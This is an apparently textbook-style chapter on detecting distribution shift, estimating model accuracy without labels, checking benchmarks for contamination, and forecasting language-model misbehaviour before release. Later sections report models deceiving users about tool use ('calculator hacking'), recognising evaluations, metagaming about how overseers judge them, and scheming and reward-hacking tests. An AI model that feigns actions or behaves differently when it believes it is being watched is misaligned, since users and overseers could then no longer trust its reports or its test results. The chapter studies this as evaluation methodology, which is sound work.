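The classifier's probabilities did best overall. Lipton and colleagues had justified using them to detect label shift, but the probabilities also detected other shifts. They probably did best partly because testing ten probabilities requires a much milder Bonferroni correction than testing hundreds of pixels. But reducing an image to ten probabilities can also hide a shift, because two different mixes of images may produce the same probabilities.

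Detection depended on the strength of the shift and the share of images it affected. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 1,000, it detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one image in ten. The averages in the table therefore depend on the mix of shifts in the experiment, and an operator can't treat them as the chance of detecting a shift in other data.

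Later work on natural shifts and smaller samples changed the ranking. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, drew 50 cases at a time from CIFAR-10.1 (a re-collected set of photographs), from the new hospital in Camelyon17, and from heart-disease records collected in several countries. The table gives detection rates with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

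| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 5% | 69% | 27% |
| Domain classifier | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| Uncertainty of a deep ensemble | 68% | 82% | 64% |

A detection rate of 4% or 5% is no better than chance here. None of these tests was best on all three datasets. The domain classifier did badly on small samples of images but was excellent on a small table of medical variables. Operators can find the test that suits their data by drawing samples from a held-out regime and counting how often each test raises an alarm.

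### Large samples also flag harmless changes

Suppose that a new regime R makes up 1% of the recent data and the rest still follows the training distribution P. At any value z, the two distributions then differ by

0.01 × |F_R(z) − F_P(z)|,

which is at most 0.01. With two samples of 1,000, the critical distance of 0.061 is far above that, so the KS test will almost always miss the new regime. With two samples of 100,000, the critical distance is 0.006, and the test can detect it. It takes about 37,000 cases in each sample to bring the critical distance down to 0.01.

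With larger samples, a test also detects changes that don't matter. If temperature readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a sensor drift of 0.1 °C produces a KS distance of about 0.008. With two samples of 100,000 readings, that difference will usually be statistically significant, even if the model's predictions barely change.

Rabanser and colleagues detected a real case of shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but their accuracy check classed the difference as harmless.

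The operator should therefore consider the size of the distance as well as its significance, although even a small distance can be serious. If the new 1% are heatwave hours, the grid may need the plant most then. Checking each input individually is often better for detecting a rare new regime. If ten of 1,000 readings are above the record, a range check flags all ten, but the KS test does not detect them.

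The formulas also assume independent cases, so with consecutive readings from one sensor, false alarms can be much more common than 5%.

### Testing every day

An operator who runs a test at the 5% level every day can expect 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by 365 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but it raises the critical KS distance for samples of 1,000 from 0.061 to 0.098. Each test also uses only that day's cases, so a small, lasting shift may never trigger an alarm. Repeating an ordinary test on a growing sample of all the cases so far would include the earlier evidence, but every repetition is another chance for a false alarm.

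A sequential test allows the operator to check as often as they like. Suppose that a model had a 5% error rate in testing, that outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, and that the operator wants to notice a rise to 15%. The operator starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after each error, and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895 after each correct prediction. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

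0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If the error rate has been 15% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 50 cases on average.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. It uses a confidence sequence, a running interval that contains the true average error at every moment with a stated probability. The alarm goes off when the lower limit for the average error since deployment began exceeds the upper limit for the error on the training distribution by more than a tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee covers the whole period of use and requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

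Averaging the error rate from the start makes late shifts slow to detect. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 1,000 cases and the tolerance is a rise of 2 percentage points, the running average needs another 250 cases to reach 7%, even without allowing for uncertainty. Restarting the test every month shortens the delay, but each restart adds to the chance of a false alarm.

Both tests need outcomes, as adaptive conformal inference does. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that outcomes are usually missing at the time of detection, which rules out many early sequential methods. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) deals with an easier case, where labels are missing but only the class proportions change.

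### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a test has detected a shift, the operator needs to know how much accuracy the model has lost. The simplest way to estimate accuracy on the new data without labels is to take the classifier's average confidence, but this estimate tends to be too high because networks often produce high confidence scores on shifted data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only labelled validation data from the training distribution and unlabelled new data:

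1. Measure the model's error rate on the validation data.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of validation cases below t equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate on the new data as the share of new cases below t.

For example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 validation cases right. The threshold is set at 0.62 because 100 validation cases, the same as the number of errors, have a confidence below it. If 230 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 77%. Those 230 cases need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as it makes about 230 errors.

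Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with the disagreement rate of two separately trained networks. For ATC, the table shows the version that measures confidence by how concentrated the class probabilities are. All figures are average absolute errors of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points:

| Shift | Average confidence | Two networks' disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
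| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, computer-generated damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar subclasses | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subclasses | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so a test image can belong to a known class but come from a subclass absent from training. ATC was again the best of the three methods, but an average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. Operators most need an estimate when the shift is hard, and those estimates were the least accurate.

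*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses several models to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. When accuracy is on the line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement needs no labels. Suppose that pairs agreeing on 90% of ordinary cases agree on 72% of the shifted ones, and pairs agreeing on 95% agree on 83%. In the notation used for accuracy on the line, this gives a = 1 and b = −0.7, so a model with 97% ordinary accuracy should have about 88% on the shifted data. The estimate is reliable only when the two lines match closely, and they may not for shifts such as the one in Camelyon17.

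### Bounds from a worst-case critic

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, estimate a lower limit on accuracy. They build on disagreement discrepancy (Dis²), a method by Rosenfeld and Garg. It trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the deployed model on data from the training distribution and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If even a critic trained for this purpose can rarely disagree, the new data leave little room for error. The bound is

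new error ≤ old error + (critic's disagreement on new data − its disagreement on old data) + sampling margin.

For example, suppose the model has an 8% error rate on 5,000 validation cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of those cases and 20% of 5,000 new ones. Disagreement has risen by 17 points, and the sampling margin at 99% confidence is 4.8 points. The model's error rate on the new data is therefore at most 8 + 17 + 4.8 ≈ 30%, so its accuracy is at least 70%.

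This requires two assumptions. From the old data to the new, the model's disagreement with the correct labels must not increase more than its disagreement with the critic. Each input must also have the same correct label in both distributions, which rules out conditional shift.

Where the two distributions overlap, Dis² trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model on similar inputs, which makes the bound too pessimistic. ODD reduces the reward for disagreement on new inputs that a domain classifier can't tell from old ones. Mishra and Liu compared the methods on many combinations of dataset and training method:

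| Method | Average error of the estimate | Estimates at or below the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |

ATC was closest on average, but it overestimated accuracy 71% of the time, and by about 8 points when it did. An operator deciding whether to keep a model running may prefer a looser bound that usually holds. The bounds were meant to hold 99% of the time, but ODD's failed in 7% of cases, so its assumptions were sometimes wrong. The table leaves out networks trained to give old and new data similar internal features. The bounds held only about three quarters of the time for those networks, probably because such training can make the distributions appear to overlap more than they do.

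### Where label-free estimates fail

Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data unless an assumption fixes how inputs relate to outcomes in the new data.

The pneumonia example from the first section shows why. In the old data 5.1% of patients cough, and in the new data 8.75% do. Suppose a classifier calls every patient healthy. If the increase in coughing comes from a label shift, 5% of patients now have pneumonia and the classifier is 95% accurate. If it comes from a covariate shift, pneumonia is still rare among patients who cough and the classifier is 99.8% accurate. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any method that gives the right accuracy for one kind of shift must give the wrong accuracy for the other.

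Conditional shift can be undetectable in unlabelled data, as explained in the first section. If only the correct labels change, ATC's estimate, the agreement between models, and the critic's bound all stay the same.

The estimates also fail when a model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new chest X-rays show untreated collapsed lungs, and a model that relies on chest tubes to detect them labels all 200 healthy with 95% confidence. With a threshold of 0.62, ATC counts all 200 as correct.

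Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in *ODP-Bench*, which tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracy. The table includes three of the four best methods overall. COTT compares the model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the validation data.

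| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement on the line | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, computer-generated damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife at new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Women with a disease (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

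If the correlation is negative, an operator who picks the model with the highest estimate will tend to get one of the worst. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the models had to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training data were women, so the models tended to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

COTT probably also fails because everyone in the CheXpert test group is ill. A better model calls more of them ill, which moves its predictions further from the mix in the validation data and lowers its estimated accuracy. This can't explain why the other two methods failed, because both usually worked well when Yu and colleagues tested them on single classes of ordinary images, without a misleading correlation.

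Rank correlation also doesn't measure how far off the accuracy estimate is for a single model, which is what an operator with one model needs to know. A method can rank 100 models perfectly while overestimating the accuracy of each by ten points.

Newer estimators do better on some shifts and worse on others. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's raw outputs to learn where its predictions tend to be right. On two shifted sets of product reviews, one version of ALSA had an average error of about 1 point, compared with almost 6 for ATC. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, its error was 6.6 points, compared with 3.9 for ATC.

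### Detectors of harmful shift

Some tests skip the estimate and try to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to hurt the model. Detectron, the method that Ginsberg and colleagues propose, does this with classifiers that disagree with the deployed one, much like the critic in Dis²:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type to match the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the recent batch. The weights make a single agreement on the training data worth more than disagreement on the whole batch.
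2. Remove the cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat up to five times.
3. Do the same with 100 batches of equal size from the training distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if the classifiers disagree on more of the recent batch than on 95 of those 100.

If the training data determine the right answers for the batch, it is hard to find classifiers that fit those data but disagree on the batch. A more sensitive version of the test measures how uncertain the group of classifiers is about each case. With batches of 50, it detected the shifts in CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and the heart-disease data 92%, 100% and 100% of the time. With batches of ten, the rates were 35%, 97% and 45%.

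All three of these shifts lower accuracy, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive but not that it ignores harmless shifts. Detectron can also require training about 500 extra classifiers, although nearly all of that training can be done before deployment. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the deployed model is the wrong type for the task.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin unless the data suggest otherwise, and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". An ordinary test instead assumes no shift unless the data show one, so a small batch usually passes. The filter uses separate labelled data to learn the probability that a prediction is correct from signals such as the model's confidence, then compares the average of that probability on the test data with the average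 on the new data.

For example, if the averages are 90% and 88% and the operator accepts a drop of up to 5 points, the estimated drop of 2 points is 3 points inside the margin. If the difference has a standard error of 1 point, that is 3 standard errors, and the model passes. With fewer cases and a standard error of 2 points, it is only 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.645 needed at the 5% level, so the result is inconclusive.

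On the FMoW satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 points. But FMoW is a favourable case, because ATC also works well there. The guarantee on wrong approvals requires the estimated probabilities to be calibrated on the new data, and they are not when the model is confidently wrong. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend regular quality checks and adjustments to the margin.

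Amoukou and colleagues combine an error estimate with a confidence sequence. They train a second model to predict the original model's errors, choose a threshold above which errors are usually large, and raise an alarm when the share of cases above it has clearly risen. The second model only has to separate high-error cases roughly from the rest. On four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still found between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually less than a quarter of the cases it selected were false positives, though the share sometimes reached 40%.

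The false-alarm guarantee holds if low-error cases that the second model wrongly selects don't become more common in deployment. The method could also miss harm, because a second model trained on old errors may not recognise new kinds of error. In these experiments, the shifts came from bringing back groups of cases that had been entirely or mostly removed from the first model's training data.

### What a few labels buy

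A small number of labels can test the model without any of these assumptions. Suppose that an operator labels 50 random recent cases from a model that used to be 95% accurate, and raises an alarm at seven or more errors. The table gives the probability of an alarm, along with a version that uses 200 labels and a limit of 18 errors:

| True accuracy | 50 labels, 7 or more errors | 200 labels, 18 or more errors |
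|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 23% | 72% |
| 85% | 64% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 90% | Over 99% |

Fifty labels are enough to detect a collapse, but a fall to 90% will go undetected about three times in four. The calculation works for every kind of shift, including conditional shift, as long as the cases are independent and the labels are correct. An operator who labels 50 cases every week should use a sequential test or otherwise allow for the repeated checks.

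A random sample of cases is best for estimating overall accuracy. To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as recent. If the model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. They report needing labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. Accuracy on these cases does not estimate accuracy on the whole batch, because they are the least like the training data.

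The operator can get both kinds of information by dividing the batch. Suppose that 10% of recent cases look unfamiliar, and the operator labels 25 random cases from that part and 25 from the rest. The model gets 10 of the unfamiliar cases wrong (40%) and 1 of the others (4%). Weighting each part by its share of the batch gives an overall error rate of

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

Simply counting 11 errors in 50 would have given an error rate of 22%. A random sample of 50 would have estimated the overall error rate about as precisely, but it would have contained only about five unfamiliar cases, too few to show how badly the model does on them.

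Labelling only low-confidence cases is risky because it misses the errors the model makes with high confidence. Labelling only the cases whose outcomes arrive first can also mislead. In the first months of a lending model's use, for example, the only known outcomes may be early defaults and early repayments.

When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as it did for the air-quality sensor in winter, the affected cases may look like any others. The operator therefore has to keep labelling randomly chosen cases over time, even when no test has detected a shift.

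## Language models and agents: when the training data are unknown

The earlier checks compare new cases with the training data or with a sample from the same source. Outsiders can't do this for most large language models, because developers rarely publish their training data. Without the training distribution P, a tester can't hold out a regime, measure the distance to the nearest training case or calculate a density ratio. As with image-text models, an input that looks unusual to the tester may be common in the training data.

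Testers therefore settle for checking whether a test is contaminated, meaning that the model trained on its questions or answers.

### Checking for memorised answers

Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. A problem written later can't be in those data word for word. If a model does worse on newer problems, it may have memorised the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate these explanations, as in this example with invented numbers:

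| | Problems from January to May | Problems from July to November |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff in June | 70% | 55% |
| Model B, cutoff in December | 72% | 70% |

Model B could have been trained on both sets, so its drop of 2 points suggests that the later problems are only slightly harder. Model A dropped by 15 points, and about 13 of those points probably come from training on the earlier problems. This assumes that training on a problem helps both models equally.

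New problems are scarce. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, has 30 problems a year. A model that solves 24 of them has a 95% Wilson interval from 63% to 90%, so only a large drop in accuracy would be detectable. A new problem may also resemble thousands that the model has practised on. The model is then still inside its training range, and the test resembles a random split with the memorised answers removed. The problems also stop being new once the next model trains on them, and a model with web search can look up the answers regardless of its training cutoff.

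Another approach is to alter known problems, for example by changing the names and numbers but keeping the method of solution. Each altered problem can be compared with its original, which makes small samples more informative. Suppose a model solves 30 of 200 problems only in the original version and 10 only in the altered one. If the alteration made no difference, these 40 problems would split about evenly, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.3. The observed gap of 20 is more than three times that.

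Such a drop shows that the score depends on the wording or the numbers, but it does not prove memorisation, because the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. The tester can alter problems written after the cutoff in the same way. If accuracy falls as much on those, the original drop is not evidence of memorisation. If an alteration changes the correct answer and the model still gives the old one, that is stronger evidence.

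Someone with access to the training data can search them for long strings from the test, although this misses paraphrases and translations. Without access, a tester can sometimes use the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Suppose a benchmark's questions were published in random order. The tester computes the probability of the questions in that order and in 99 other random orders. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, if the model didn't train on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. If it does rank highest, that is strong evidence that the file was in the training data. A lower rank is little evidence that it wasn't, since the model may have trained on the questions in another order. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so they can't be tested this way. Neither check measures how many points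 the contamination added to the score.

A private test set avoids most of this as long as it stays private, but testing a model on someone else's servers means sending them the questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a non-profit that tests AI agents, notes that its private tasks require a provider that retains no data. Developers who see their scores repeatedly can also choose the versions that do best on the private questions without reading them. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound, so they have to trust the test's owner.

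### Resampling real conversations

An uncontaminated test can still be a poor sample of what people ask. Test designers tend to write prompts that are difficult, dangerous or easy to score. Most users don't choose their prompts for these qualities, so there is a shift between the test and deployment whatever data the model was trained on.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to remove this shift at OpenAI by building the test from real conversations. Their method has five steps:

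1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a procedure for detecting each kind, and use its rate among the responses as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

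The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the production rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the other releases were retrospective.

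Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The Wilson intervals for these proportions, 67% to 99% and 29% to 77%, overlap. Challenging Prompts also have a bias much like that of the forecaster's dilemma. Each prompt was chosen because an earlier model failed on it, partly by chance, so even the same model would tend to fail less often on a second attempt.

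The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that nothing would change (p = 0.66), although Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that it would. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

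The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

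r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4 in use) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4 in use)].

The factor in the left-hand brackets measures the effect of using older conversations. The right-hand factor measures how far the simulated environment, including the tools, differs from the real one. These environment differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So between these releases, changes in what users wrote mattered less than flaws in the simulated environment. That might not hold for a release that lets users do something new, since older conversations contain no requests for it.

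The rates before and after release can also agree closely and both be wrong. Another language model detected the misbehaviour in both cases, so anything it overlooked is missing from both rates. The sample left out business customers, programmers' direct use of the models, and conversations with attached files.

As OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually can't share users' conversations with outsiders because they are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older models from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Because WildChat is public, a model may also have trained on it, which would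 reintroduce contamination.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat assistants. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each action affects its next input. A new model can therefore cause a distribution shift by acting differently from the old one. Running an untested agent on real systems doesn't solve the problem, because it could do the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

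Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model, the judge, then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. The judge works like the domain classifier in the previous section, so another classifier might likewise still find a difference. Both models were versions of GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same details.

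### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell a test from real use, or that it reasons on the assumption that it is being tested. This matters for measurement if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate u when it doesn't. If it takes a share d of conversations for tests, the observed rate is

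d·a + (1 − d)·u.

In a test, d may be close to 1, while in real use it should be close to 0. If d is exactly 1 in the test, the test itself creates a hard shift. Its results then contain no information about u, and the argument about two functions applies.

Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how its overseers will judge it).

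| Source of the conversations | Classified as evaluation | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (earning credit by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
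| AIME, public mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

Keeping a test private evidently does not prevent it from being recognized as a test. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with school work.

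The classification column shows what the model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it considers while working on a task. The written reasoning column covers only what the model considered and put into words, so it may omit some of what influenced the model. The true value of d for an alignment test could lie anywhere between the values in the two columns.

That share can also change during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If a were 1% and u were 10% (invented rates), and training changed neither, the measured rate of misbehaviour would still fall from 9.8% to 8.1%, which would look like an improvement. If the model recognised 99% of the tests without saying so, the measured rate would be 1.1%, while the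 rate in real use, with d at 5%, would be 9.6%.

These calculations assume that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, which the rates in the table don't establish. Williams and colleagues do report that a monitor judged this awareness to have affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. A tester could measure the effect directly by running the same task with and without the features that reveal it is a test and comparing the rates of misbehaviour.

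### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even a test with realistic prompts can miss rare failures if it includes far fewer conversations than deployment will. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3% by the bound from the section on held-out tests, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

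Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt than ordinary testing does, which records only a single response. A language model can respond to the same prompt in many ways, so even a prompt that gets a refusal may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p. With a single response, p = 0.0001 nearly always looks the same as p = 0.

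They then use extreme value theory, which an earlier section applied to the largest errors of a regression model, to forecast the highest p in a much larger set of prompts:

1. Measure p for each of the m prompts in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above it.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
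5. To forecast for n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

(The formula for Q(n) printed in the paper has the opposite sign for b, apparently a slip, since it does not follow from the line before it.) Putting the last two steps together gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a),

so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that only one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and only one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of 2/3, and continuing in the same way gives:

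| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p expected | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly find no prompt that works, but a million prompts would probably include one that works about once in 15 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the fitted slope. If the factor were 3/4 instead of 2/3, the highest p expected among a million prompts would be 2% instead of 6.5%.

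The risk can also come from many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful response, instead of from a single high-risk prompt. If pᵢ is the probability that prompt i produces a harmful response, the probability of at least one harmful response across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 prompts with p = 0.00001 each, this probability is about 63%. Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing values of p from the test results and, for the extreme tail, from the fitted line.

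They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base model of each. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

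The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to investigate, but should not treat it as a precise failure rate.

The method is also hard for outsiders to use. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated p from the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer. Without access to those probabilities, a tester would need about a million responses to a single prompt to see a harmful answer with p = 0.000001 once.

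The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that people don't adapt their requests after a refusal. Even if both assumptions hold, the forecasts can fail because the tail may not follow the same pattern beyond the ten highest scores. For example, one prompt in 100,000 might contain an unusual phrase that almost always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 1% chance of including the phrase, so the fitted line would usually not account for it, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts would have a 63% chance.

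### Time horizons at the edge of the task suite

METR's time horizons show what happens when a model outgrows the test. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. For a task of length t and a horizon h, the curve has the form

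odds of success = (h / t)^β,

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. "At least" reflects this limit and is not a statistical lower bound, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. The upper end of the interval is 6.5 times the lower end, equivalent to almost eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

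With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the curve fitted to shorter ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, so its odds there are 4. Solving for h gives 4 × 4^(1/β) hours:

| Slope β | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 16 hours | 29 hours |

Running each task more often adds little information. METR runs every task six times, so five tasks give 30 runs. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.67. Thirty such runs give about as much information as seven independent ones, by the correction from the section on held-out tests.

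The analysis then starts to affect the estimated horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients small. Correcting it lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In the example above, a slope 10% too flat would raise the estimated horizon from 16 hours to almost 19.

Another assumption is that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the relation was close to linear. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.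 The present tasks can't show whether the curve flattens or steepens again past 16 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the trend than about any one model's horizon. One exception would be if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

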